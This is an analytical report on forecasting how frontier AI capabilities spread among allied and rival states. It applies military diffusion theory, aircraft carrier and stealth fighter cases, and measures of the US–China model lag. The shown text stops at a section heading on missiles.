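# Forecasting How Frontier AI Capabilities Spread Among Allied and Rival States

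## What spreads, and how the spread is measured

Military diffusion is the spread of a weapon, a technology or a way of fighting from the state that first has it to other states. Political scientists and defence analysts study how fast it happens and which states never catch up, mostly from past cases such as the aircraft carrier, the atomic bomb and the guided missile. In 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia, the United States could find and hit targets with guided weapons in ways that most of its allies could not. It also kept its lead over rivals, and *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts, 2013) still described long-range precision strike as close to an American monopoly.

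Forecasters now ask whether artificial intelligence will repeat that pattern. The most capable AI models come from companies in the United States and China. Forecasters also ask whether the capability will spread beyond those countries, whether that would take months or decades, and whether allies would have it sooner than rivals. The answers depend on which part of the capability is meant, because precision strike and AI both consist of linked parts that spread at different speeds.

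### One strike, from sighting to crater

Precision strike is attack with guided weapons on targets that the attacker has located, usually at a distance. *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts 2007) defines a guided weapon as one that can home on its target or aim-point after release. The rest of the capability, which finds targets and directs forces to them, is called C4ISR (command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance). DSIAC, an information centre of the US Defense Department, includes procedures and techniques as well as equipment in its definition of C4ISR, which matters for judging how easily another state could copy it.

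At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, two weeks into the invasion of Iraq, somebody supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course for the spot, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater. Benitez (2017), in *It's About Time*, uses this strike to introduce the six steps that American officers call the kill chain. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lays out the work in each step:

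| Step | What has to happen | Weapon or network |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A sensor detects something that may be a target | Network |
| Fix | More sensors turn to it; analysts confirm its identity and exact position | Network |
| Track | Sensors keep hold of it; if they lose it, the fix step starts again | Network |
| Target | Staff in an operations centre choose an effect and a weapon, check the legal limits and the risk to civilians, and get approval | Network |
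| Engage | The centre sends the order; the operator attacks | Weapon, and the link that carries the order |
| Assess | Sensors examine the result; commanders decide whether to strike again | Network |

In Baghdad, about 48 of the roughly 60 minutes had passed before the bomber turned, and the strike itself took the remaining twelve. The bombs landed where the crew sent them, but Hussein survived, and American troops captured him eight months later.

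Acton's *Cyber Weapons and Precision-Guided Munitions* distinguishes precision from accuracy. A weapon is precise if it hits its aim-point, and accurate only if the intended target is there. In 1999 American planners had the correct street address of a Yugoslav military procurement office, matched it to the wrong building, and destroyed the Chinese embassy with bombs that hit their aim-points. The 1991 Gulf War gives a larger example. Coalition aircraft flew about 1,460 sorties against targets connected with Iraq's Scud missiles, some 215 of them against the mobile launchers, without one confirmed kill. The coalition had the aircraft and bombs it needed, but its sensors could not find the launchers.

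For this reason Watts sorts strikes by whether they need a live network, not by how far the weapon flies. On the first night of the 1991 war, an F-117 dropped a laser-guided bomb on a Baghdad telephone exchange. Planners already knew where the building was, and the pilot aimed with the aircraft's own infrared equipment, so Watts counts the strike as short-range and compares its targeting process to that of Second World War bombers. He counts a strike by a Reaper drone over Pakistan, flown by satellite link from Nevada, as long-range even when the missile flies only a short way. A state that buys guided bombs can hit a fixed target whose location it knows, such as the telephone exchange. To hit a moving vehicle, it also needs sensors over a wide area, fast command and control, and people who have practised using them together.

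### From chips to work

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time, so a model may lose that status within months. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, defines the frontier model on a given date as the highest-scoring model then available to the public or paying customers. This definition is workable, but it excludes the models that leading developers keep in-house, which include some of their best.

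Building a useful AI system starts with compute, the computing power for training and running models. In practice, compute means specialised chips, housed by the tens of thousands in data centres. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a cluster of 100,000 such chips as the working unit of the frontier in 2026. A cluster of that size costs three to five billion dollars and draws roughly 130 to 180 megawatts. The International AI Safety Report, as Inside Privacy summarises it, attributes recent progress to better algorithms and larger, better datasets as well as compute.

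The next step is training. The chips process an enormous amount of text, code and other data, gradually adjusting the numbers inside the model to improve its outputs. These learned numbers are called weights, and Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Unlike anything in the Baghdad strike, the weights are a file, and anyone who has it and enough compute can run the model without repeating the training.

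Running a trained model is called inference, and users can get it in two ways. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers or a partner's, and customers pay to use the model over the internet. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and customers can run the model on their own machines. Either way, an organisation still has to connect the model to its data, decide what it may do unsupervised, train staff and check the output. This last step is much more like C4ISR than a bomb, because it consists largely of procedures and practice, which nobody can download.

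### Building, access and use

This report distinguishes three capabilities that can spread. Building is the ability to make a frontier model, access is the ability to run or rent one, and use is the ability to get military or economic results from one.

Most states have access to frontier models without building their own. Before June 2026, a ministry or bank in an allied country could rent the best American models much as an American firm could. That month, a US export order led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to switch two of them off for every customer, and allied users had no substitute of their own at that level. States also differ in how much control they have over their access. Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish sovereignty over training from sovereignty over inference, which means control of the machines that run a model. They estimate that sovereignty over inference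 for a state's most sensitive work costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. If a government runs a model with published weights on its own servers, no foreign government can switch it off, though it may not be the best model available.

India uses AI without building frontier models. Its government supports Sarvam, a family of models trained on Indian languages, and deploys them in health and education. India depends on foreign chips and capital for this, and Woodward and Rogoyski judge the programme by its relevance in deployment rather than by parity with the leaders. The definition of building has to specify frontier models, because otherwise it would include the United Arab Emirates, which built Falcon-40B in the spring of 2023. Falcon-40B scores about 104 on the research group Epoch AI's index, against 126 for the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released that March.

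It is rarer for a state to build a technology without using it, and the standard example is the aircraft carrier. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, recalls that the Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a way to supply spotter planes for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies turned it into a mobile airfield. Watts notes a variant in precision strike, where France and Britain long had the technical ability to develop long-range strike networks but chose not to pay for them.

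Access to a stronger model can also help a developer build its own, because the developer can train on the stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. How much this helps is disputed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether distillation and talent can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute spending, which many Chinese and open-model companies face.

### Four measures

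The first two measures compare models. The capability lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower matching it. Analysts can't measure this from release dates alone, because companies release strong and weak models together. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, came out on the same day with clearly different abilities. Analysts therefore need a common score, and many use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one number. Its scale sets OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

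Epoch AI's headline figure for how far China lags the United States is the average of the lags it calculates for each day. It takes the best Chinese model on that day, finds the last day on which the leading American model was no better (within one point), and counts the time between the two dates. For example, the first Chinese model to surpass GPT-4 appeared in May 2024, which gives a lag of 14 months at that point.

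The measured lag depends on how "no better" is defined. When Epoch AI compared open-weight with closed models, it recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed one in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. This lenient test gave an average lag of four months for early 2026. On the same data, requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher gave an average lag of six months.

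The second measure is the score gap, the difference between the best models' scores on the same day. *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, but this figure does not show how long the gap would take to close.

The gap and the lag can move in opposite directions. Suppose Country B follows Country A, whose best model scores 100 at the start of year 1. Country A's best score rises by 12 points during that year and by 4 points a year after that.

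| | Country A | Country B | Gap | When A had B's score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year 2 | 112 | 106 | 6 points | Middle of year 1 | 6 months |
| Start of year 4 | 120 | 117 | 3 points | Three months into year 3 | 9 months |

Country B has halved its gap with A in points, but its lag in months has grown by half because A's progress has slowed so much that each remaining point now represents more time. When progress speeds up, the same gap in points represents less time. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, while models without that ability gained 6 a year. A gap of seven points is 14 months of progress at the slower rate and six months at the faster one. The lag in months is more useful for estimating how long a lead will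 last, though the gap in points is a better guide to how two models would do against each other tomorrow.

A third measure is a state's share of world compute, which affects both its ability to build models and how many copies of a model it can run at once. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the compute behind frontier AI. Shares are hard to assign when the country that hosts the hardware doesn't control it. Kenya is using its geothermal power to develop data-centre capacity, but the hardware and platforms are foreign, and a chip in Kenya controlled by an American company could reasonably count toward either country's share.

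The last measure, and the usual one in the study of weapons, is the number of states that hold a capability. This number depends on where the threshold is set. In 2013 Watts named one state with long-range precision strike and ten that produced short-range guided weapons. In AI, the fifty top-ranked models all come from two countries, so two states count as builders. If only the models at the very top count, the number falls to one, because every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American.

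None of the four measures whether AI is in use. An air force in a country with a four-month lag may have no working AI system. Even for models, the choice of metric matters a great deal. SPAR Research (2026) found that the measured gap between the United States and China varied almost fivefold depending on the metric.

### Choosing the past cases

Forecasting by reference class means predicting an outcome from the record of similar past cases rather than from the details of the case at hand. Someone planning a new kitchen can estimate how long it will take by adding up the time for each job, or by asking how long the neighbours' kitchens took. The second method is often better if the neighbours' kitchens were similar.

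In the early 1990s many American observers expected long-range precision strike to spread fairly quickly, and they had plenty of precedents. Japan and the United States had overtaken Britain in carriers by the late 1930s, and the American monopoly on atomic weapons had ended in 1949, after four years. Yet by the early 2010s nobody had come close to matching the American strike network. A forecaster who models AI on the atomic bomb will expect rivals to catch up within a few years, while one who models it on precision strike may expect a lead of twenty years or more. The forecast also depends on whether catching up means acquiring a capability or reaching parity, since the Soviet Union had the bomb by 1949 but reached parity in intercontinental nuclear arms only in the early 1970s.

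Horowitz doubts that weapons are the right class to compare AI with, because he sees it as closer to electricity or the combustion engine, which many other technologies draw on. If civilian firms drive AI and armed forces can adapt what those firms make, military uses should spread fast. If the important uses come out of military research, or if only the richest states can afford the compute, the leaders should keep their advantage. Horowitz was writing in 2018 about narrow systems built for single tasks, but the condition about compute seems more plausible now than it did then.

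Woodward and Rogoyski draw on past attempts to control technology. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption, but this failed because anybody could copy the software. The United States also kept the power to deny others GPS signals, and Europe, Russia and China each paid for their own satellite system, even though Europe had been a US ally for decades. During the Cold War, Western states jointly restricted sales of machines and blueprints to the Soviet bloc.

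These cases disagree partly because they match different parts of AI development and use. Published weights resemble encryption software, a rented model resembles a satellite signal that its owner can withdraw, and chips resemble the machines on the Cold War lists. The closest match for putting a model to work inside an army is probably the strike network, which took years of practice. Acton compares guided weapons and cyber weapons in this piecemeal way, checking whether the likeness holds for reconnaissance and then for damage assessment, and finds places where it does not. For example, a target's physical location is central to bombing but rarely matters to a hacker. A forecast for AI probably needs separate reference classes for building, access and use, and the three may give different estimates of how many years the spread takes.

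## Adoption-capacity theory: money and organisation

The American international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz expected military methods to spread quickly. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he reasoned that states have no higher authority to protect them, so a state that falls behind its rivals risks losing a war. He expected states under that pressure to copy the strongest power's weapons and methods. If Waltz was right, no military lead lasts long, and a forecaster mainly needs to know which states feel threatened.

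The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 fits this view well, but Horowitz (2018) points out that other cases fit it badly. By the mid-nineteenth century every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph, yet the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move large forces quickly, and other armies reorganised only afterwards. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

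Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, explains the spread of military innovations with adoption-capacity theory. To adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs enough money to buy or build the technology, and its armed forces must be able to change how they recruit, train and operate. Innovations differ in how much money and organisational change they require, and Horowitz argues that these requirements largely determine how fast an innovation spreads and which states gain from it.

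He applies the theory to major military innovations, meaning large changes in how leading armed forces fight, so a new weapon alone does not qualify. The *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies (2018) explains that each innovation has a "demonstration point", when a first mover shows the world roughly what it can do. Hiroshima was the demonstration point for the atomic bomb. Other states can then adopt the innovation, try to counter it, ally with a state that has it, or stay neutral.

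### How Horowitz measures the two demands

Financial intensity is the money and other resources a state must mobilise to adopt an innovation. Horowitz looks mainly at the cost of each unit, such as one aircraft carrier. He also asks whether the underlying technology has civilian uses, because if it does, firms will develop and spread it at their own expense. Railways carried Prussian troops, but merchants also wanted them for freight, so many countries built dense networks and no army kept a railway advantage for long. Stealth aircraft have no commercial market, so a government that wants them has to pay for the research itself, and very few have succeeded.

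Organisational capital is harder to pin down. Horowitz borrows the idea from business research, where it stands for the part of a firm's market value that its physical assets don't account for. In an armed force it covers doctrine, education and training, and he uses three measures of it:

- **Critical task.** This is what the force thinks it is for. A force that defines its job broadly can change its methods more easily than one that identifies the job with a particular method. Horowitz reads internal documents to judge this. He rates the US Marines as broader than the US Army, whose attachment to heavy firepower in Vietnam made it slow to learn counterinsurgency.
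- **Experiment.** Horowitz uses budget data to see how much a force spends on trying out new ways of fighting.
- **Age.** He counts the years since the state last changed its regime or lost a major war. Over time an organisation collects procedures, and people whose rank depends on those procedures, and any of them may block a change. A defeat or a revolution clears many of them out.

Horowitz uses the first mover's organisational capital to estimate how much an innovation requires. A state should succeed in adopting the innovation if its money and organisational capital exceed what is required. The rule is clear, but it depends a good deal on one country. If the first mover was far more flexible than it needed to be, the rule overstates how hard the innovation is to adopt.

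The theory also risks circular reasoning. If the only evidence that a navy was flexible is that it adopted the carrier, its flexibility cannot explain the adoption. Horowitz recognises this and tries to measure capacity as it stood before the innovation appeared. The reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies thinks the problem remains, because Horowitz never fully defines organisational capital and because an old organisation may have survived by being good at change.

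### Four combinations

An innovation can demand a lot or a little of each resource, which gives four combinations.

| Money | Organisational change | Speed of spread | Who adopts | Effect on the balance of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Fastest | Most states that want it | The first mover's advantage soon disappears |
| High | Low | Limited by cost, faster if the cost falls | Rich states; others tend to ally with one of them | Existing great powers pull further ahead |
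| Low | High | Limited by how many forces can reorganise | Flexible forces, including small and poor ones | Established powers may lose ground |
| High | High | Slowest | Very few | The first mover keeps its lead longest, unless it fails to reorganise |

Cost and organisational difficulty both slow the spread of an innovation, but they favour different states. Expensive innovations favour wealthy ones. Horowitz adds in his doctoral dissertation, the first version of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, that more states choose an alliance over adoption as unit costs rise and commercial uses become scarcer. Innovations that require organisational upheaval can handicap those same wealthy states, because a successful force has the most invested in its existing methods. Leading powers often don't recognise this handicap until they have lost their lead.

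Horowitz's cases cover three of the four rows. He classes carrier warfare as high on both demands, nuclear weapons as high on money and low on organisation, suicide terrorism as low on money and high on organisation, and the battle fleet as medium on both. He has no case of an innovation that is low on both, so his prediction for that row rests only on the logic of the theory. This gap matters for forecasting AI, because a model with published weights may be close to that row for a state that already owns the machines to run it.

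### Carriers, battle fleets and the bomb

Aircraft carriers are the theory's best example of an organisational barrier. The Royal Navy at first failed to see the carrier as a striking force, partly because it had succeeded with battleships and battleship admirals ran the service. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships. Carriers remained hard to use even after everybody understood their value, because a crew has to launch and recover aircraft while the ship works with escorts, submarines and other aircraft. By 2018 the Chinese navy had spent two decades on this and was only just becoming competent. According to Al Jundi's summary of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the Soviet navy had money and experts who had studied Germany's naval experience. Yet it never built a carrier comparable to the American ones.

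Most states responded to aircraft carriers in other ways. Many bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten them, and others relied on the American fleet, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*. Horowitz also distinguishes the spread of the ships from the spread of carrier warfare, which lagged far behind after the Second World War.

How strongly the case supports him depends on what he counts as success. The Yale Review of International Studies reviewer complains that he seems to count only an American-style supercarrier with its full escort, which leaves out France's smaller *Charles de Gaulle*. On a graded scale, France would be nearly successful and the American monopoly would look less complete. A rival explanation for the Soviet failure is that the Soviet Union, a land power that could threaten American carriers with submarines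 and missiles, had less need of a large carrier fleet than the United States did.

The battle fleet of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries is a less extreme case. Its central innovation, the all-big-gun steel battleship, or dreadnought, was so much better than earlier ships that it devalued every older fleet, including Britain's, which was the largest. Germany started behind but had no large fleet of old ships to convert or abandon, and it narrowed the gap. Strategic Studies Quarterly's reviewer reports that the battle fleet spread as Horowitz's theory predicts. A leading state that measures its advantage by what it already owns can be surprised when a new technology makes those holdings less valuable.

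Nuclear weapons are expensive to get and, by Horowitz's account, comparatively easy to absorb. Even a crude bomb is enormously powerful, and an air force that can deliver ordinary bombs has to change little about how it works to deliver a nuclear one. Horowitz argues that cost held down the number of nuclear states, and that many states able to build a bomb accepted American protection and its obligations instead. The barrier has fallen over time as information spread and more scientists gained nuclear experience. A state can also pay for a nuclear programme gradually, which it can't do with a carrier because a half-built carrier is useless. In an appendix, Horowitz adds a survival model, which estimates how likely a state without the bomb is to acquire it in a given period.

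The theory's neglect of motive matters most for North Korea, which got the bomb with one of the world's poorest economies. The Yale reviewer uses the case to argue that a state which wants an innovation badly enough will find the means. The reviewer also cites South Korea, which gave up its own programme after the United States extended its nuclear protection, as a state whose motive changed while its capacity did not. In his book, Horowitz replies to such arguments that motives may explain which states try to adopt an innovation but do not explain which of them succeed, and that analysts often infer a threat from the adoption they want to explain. Both points are fair, but military spending ranges from about 1 to 10 per cent of GDP, and capacity alone cannot explain why one state spends ten times the share that another does.

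### Counting terrorist groups

Horowitz's case with the most data concerns armed groups rather than states. His *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) treats suicide bombing as an innovation that costs very little money but requires extensive organisational change. A widely cited estimate of the cost of a bomb is $150. Terrorist groups had usually trained their members to escape capture and withstand interrogation, so a group that took up suicide attacks had to recruit and train differently and accept the certain loss of people.

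Hezbollah began its suicide bombing campaign in Lebanon in 1982, the year Horowitz gives for its founding, before it had established routines. Al-Qaeda had money, members and weapons in the 1990s but still sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah, despite their religious differences, before it bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998. The Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland, founded in 1969, never adopted suicide bombing. Its documents listed the safety of its volunteers among the criteria for a successful operation.

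Horowitz then looked for the same pattern across all terrorist groups. He began with 823 groups in a database covering 1968 to 2006 and kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. Of these, 41 had used suicide bombing. He used logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic of a group changed the odds that it ever adopted the tactic. Reliable data on experiments and critical tasks did not exist, so he measured organisational capital by age alone, counted as the years from the group's founding to 2006.

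In Horowitz's simplest model, each additional year of a group's age lowered its odds of adoption by about 6 per cent, so ten years roughly halved them. The effect was smaller but still statistically significant after he controlled for the groups' motives, their links to al-Qaeda and whether they came from Lebanon, Israel and the Palestinian territories, or Iraq after the 2003 invasion. When he let the effect differ between religious groups and others, the estimated chance of adoption for religious groups was 50 to 60 per cent in their first five years, 27 per cent at fifteen and 15 per cent at twenty-two. For other groups it never exceeded 7.5 per cent, and the effect of age was not statistically significant.

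Horowitz explains this by arguing that religious networks carried practical knowledge from group to group, and that a flexible organisation helps only if it has others to learn from. His finding that a link to al-Qaeda raised the odds of adoption supports this. But the age effect comes from a narrow set of groups, since 69 of the 75 religious groups in the data were Islamic and there were no religious adopters outside Islam for comparison.

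### Does age measure flexibility?

In *The spread of military innovations* (2014), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli reworked the analysis and concluded that it does not support the theory. After Horowitz replied, they restated their case in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015). Their most damaging objection there is that Horowitz counts a group's age back from 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and lasted one year has an age of 23, while one that formed in 2005 and lasted one year has an age of 1. Neither had time to grow a bureaucracy. The number measures when a group appeared, and 18 of the 41 adopters appeared after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

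The 50 to 60 per cent figure therefore describes religious groups that formed in roughly the five years before 2006, many of which may have formed to fight in the way al-Qaeda had just made famous. The regression cannot show whether they were flexible organisations that took up a new method or new organisations that wanted it from the start.

Horowitz replied that the theory concerns when a group started relative to the innovation's debut. Groups founded before 1981 already had settled habits when suicide bombing appeared, unlike later groups. He ran new tests that accounted for each group's last active year, and he dropped groups that had ended before 1987. He had also listed groups' ages in the year they adopted suicide bombing, and most were young. Gilli and Gilli answered that groups that started later also had more years of exposure to other groups' attacks. A group active from 1977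 to 1987 had seen very few suicide attacks, while one active from 1987 to 1997 had seen the campaigns of the Tamil Tigers and Hamas.

Gilli and Gilli also disputed whether age is the right measure. Horowitz draws on Clayton Christensen's research into why established firms fail, and Christensen wrote mostly about large firms. Gilli and Gilli therefore sorted the groups into four bands by membership, from under 100 to over 10,000. They took the theory to predict that larger groups would be less likely to adopt, but size either made no significant difference or made adoption more likely. Horowitz called size theoretically irrelevant and the bands too wide, since one ran from 100 to 1,000 members. In a footnote to his original article, however, he had suggested that size might work against adoption and regretted the lack of data.

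They also object that Horowitz counts every group that did not adopt suicide bombing as unable to, when some may not have wanted to. They expected groups to choose suicide attacks when the enemy was too well armoured for ordinary methods, and measured this by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers. Once they included this measure, a group's age was not significant at the 5 per cent level in seven of nine models. Horowitz objected that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, and that the vehicle data stop in 2001, before the peak of the tactic. In *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings*, Braun and Genkin (2014) offer another explanation of who adopts the tactic, arguing that a collectivist culture makes it more acceptable.

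Gilli and Gilli make the stronger case about counting age, though their own measure of motive is rough. A result that loses significance does not show that organisation had no effect, and they do not claim that it does. Elsewhere they argue that organisational problems limit the spread of drone warfare. The exchange weakens the main large-sample test of organisational capital, so this half of the theory rests mostly on a few histories, such as that of the aircraft carrier. Analysts still have no tested measure of organisational capital for predicting which armies will use AI well.

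### Horowitz's two scenarios for AI

Horowitz built his theory for mature innovations, and in 2018 he judged that no armed force had yet used AI in a way that qualified as a mature innovation. He therefore reasoned from the properties of AI, which he calls an enabler because it can steer a vehicle, search images or help coordinate a battle. An enabler may not spread at a single rate, because each use has its own cost and organisational demands.

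Horowitz next asks what a unit of AI costs. A human pilots the Reaper drone remotely, and an autonomous version could look identical because the difference would be in the software. Software is easy to copy, but developers need a lot of computing hardware to train the more advanced algorithms. Horowitz expected running the finished algorithm to take far less. That still holds for a single copy, though a model with trillions of weights needs substantial hardware even to run.

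Horowitz's two scenarios depend mainly on whether the important military uses come from commercial products. If they do, firms in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore could become leaders or fast followers. He compares this to steel, chemicals and electricity in the late nineteenth century, when many countries competed and leads were hard to hold. Armed forces with similar technology would have to compete on numbers and methods. In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany won the Battle of France because it had a better idea of how to use them together. Fast spread would particularly help rich countries with small populations, such as Australia, which could replace scarce soldiers with machines.

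In the other scenario, the most valuable uses have no civilian equivalent. An algorithm that directs a whole battle at machine speed resembles few commercial products, and even image recognition needs protection against jamming and deception before an army can trust it. Rivals would have to make their own breakthroughs or steal the technology, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. If training remained too expensive for firms in most countries, AI would also spread only through trade, agreements between governments or espionage. Competition would then stay among the leading military powers, which he named as the United States, China and Russia.

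Several signs that would tell the scenarios apart follow from this reasoning.

| What to watch | AI spreads fast | AI stays scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | Falls within reach of firms in many countries | Stays beyond firms in most countries |
| Source of military uses | Armies adapt commercial products | Armies need systems that no civilian would buy |
| Openness | Developers publish their tools, as Google did with TensorFlow in 2015 | Key parts are secret, and rivals must steal or reinvent them |
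| Adapting to war | Commercial versions work with modest changes | Protection against jamming and hacking takes long, specialised work |

Frontier models come from commercial firms that sell them widely, but they cost so much to train that very few firms can compete. Horowitz foresaw the cost problem, but his concept of financial intensity combines unit cost with civilian origin. For frontier models, the high cost implies high intensity and the civilian origin implies low intensity. Building a frontier model has a very high financial intensity. Access to one can be cheap as long as the developer is willing to sell, and use depends mostly on organisation.

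Horowitz expected armed forces to adopt the organisationally easiest uses of AI first. Project Maven, an American programme to automate the analysis of drone video, relieves analysts of work and threatens no powerful group inside the armed forces. Swarms of cheap autonomous aircraft would threaten the fighter pilots who dominate the air force, and systems that manage battles would require new specialists and new rules for promotion. He saw a warning in the US Navy's choice of an unmanned refuelling aircraft to support its piloted jets instead of an armed, stealthy drone developed from its experimental X-47B. Other scholars put more weight on the complexity of modern weapons as a barrier to copying.

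Horowitz's analysis concerned narrow AI, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. He set general AI aside as too uncertain, citing surveys in which only half of AI researchers expected a system able to write a best-selling book by 2049. A single frontier model can now do many tasks, so the line between commercial and military AI is harder to draw than he assumed. An army may now rent or download the same model that an insurance company uses, and much of the military-only work has moved to data, security and training.

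### What Horowitz argued in 2025 and 2026

After writing the 2018 article, Horowitz became a Pentagon official responsible for emerging capabilities, and he now puts even more weight on organisation. In *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview from the autumn of 2025, he repeated that first movers gain most from technologies that are expensive and exclusively military. He argued that the best models will not help the United States if its armed forces and intelligence agencies are slow to adopt them, a case he also made with Radha Plumb, the Pentagon's former chief digital and AI officer, in *What America Gets Wrong About the AI Race*. He graded the Pentagon's progress on new technology at C+ to B−.

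Horowitz also addressed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he had left out in 2018. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025), which he wrote with Lauren Kahn, rejects the view that the first country to reach AGI will lock everyone else out. In the interview he summarised their argument that the history of technology gives little support to the idea of one decisive breakthrough, and that the commercial rewards are large enough to keep many firms competing, so a state that falls behind in adoption has time to catch up. In February 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations listed another article by the pair, *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*.

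His argument that adoption matters more than models is strongest when a state can get a good model. American forces can usually take that for granted. An allied army that has reorganised itself around a rented American model may have all the organisational capital it needs and still lose the capability overnight to an export order like the one of June 2026.

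## System complexity and general skills: why copying may be harder or easier

A state that can't count on renting a foreign model might try to copy one. Horowitz has written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and most scholars of international relations assumed the same. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli disagree. They argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have become so complex that a rival can steal the plans and still fail to build the weapon. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies technologies that nearly every industry uses, such as electricity. He argues that the country that trains the most people to use them gains the most, whoever invented them.

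### The advantage of backwardness

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron described an "advantage of backwardness". A latecomer can use the leader's discoveries, skip its failed experiments and spend the savings on improving the design. Japan did this with battleships. In 1905 its navy relied mostly on British-made warships. It bought foreign examples, tested them exhaustively and improved on them, and by 1912–13 it had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

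Gilli and Gilli accept that such copying used to work, but argue that it depended on two conditions. The copier needed what they call absorptive capacity, the laboratories, factories and skilled people able to use a foreign design. The leader's know-how also had to reach the copier before the weapon went out of date. In their view, growing complexity has undermined both conditions.

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Any new part may clash with existing ones, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. Much of the work goes into integration, which means getting everything to function together. A perfectly made part may corrode early because of the metal next to it, and three screws that stick out by less than an eighth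 of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's ability to avoid radar detection.

The need for this precision has separated arms factories from civilian ones. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce moved from cars to aircraft engines and had a reliable, powerful engine within a year. Since 1945, makers of military aircraft engines have used machine tools more precise than any commercial company needs. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to reproduce them.

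The know-how has also become harder to pass on. Scholars call it tacit because engineers learn much of it by trial and error and cannot fully write it down. It is also held more by organisations than by individuals. A team of fifty engineers designed the F-117 stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector from the F-35 project could take away only a fraction of its knowledge. Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. When the United States needed more Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, to refurbish them, it had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who had made it in the 1980s had left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million.

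### The Dreadnought and the stealth fighter

To test the argument, Gilli and Gilli compare two rising powers that each tried to copy the leading weapon of the day. They chose China because it has exploited globalisation and computer espionage more than any other country, so it should have succeeded quickly if these make imitation easy.

| | Germany and the battleship | China and the stealth fighter |
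|---|---|---|
| Original enters service | HMS *Dreadnought*, 1906 | F-22, 2005 |
| Copier's experience | Little more than a decade of warship production | Soviet aircraft designs of the 1950s and 1960s |
| Access to foreign know-how | Limited, and often unused | Very large, through spying, purchases and joint ventures |
| Growth in military spending | Doubled, 1890–1916 | Roughly tenfold, 1991–2017 |
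| Result | Parity or better within three to five years | An inferior aircraft after about twenty years |

Germany made a poor start. Its naval yards had known about the all-big-gun design since 1903 but kept working on older designs until late 1905, and Admiral Tirpitz, who led the navy, obstructed research on turbines. Even so, German firms without foreign partners were making modern turbines by 1910–11. Krupp's six-inch armour protected a ship about as well as eight inches of the British equivalent. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the British hit with 2.45 per cent of their shells and the Germans with 2.3 per cent.

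China had far more help. Its hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. It also obtained the wreck of an F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017 with small forward wings that make it easier to detect. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, but the engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. At the Zhuhai airshow in November 2018, three of the four J-20s on display flew with Russian engines.

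The savings from imitation also look modest. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates of $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, and put China's cost advantage at 14 to 20 per cent. Those prices imply an advantage of 16 to 30 per cent, which is still small for a country that copied so much. Gilli and Gilli add that the United States would have to spend $10 billion just to restart F-22 production six years after ending it.

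The engine evidence is convincing, but the comparison with Germany does not isolate the effect of complexity. Germany already had Krupp, one of the world's best steelmakers, while China began with aircraft designs several decades old. Some of the difference in speed may come from how far behind each country started. The evidence on the J-20's electronics is thin. The brothers had little information about its radar and inferred weakness there from Chinese media reports of trouble with its flight-control software, which is easier to write.

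### Missiles and second place

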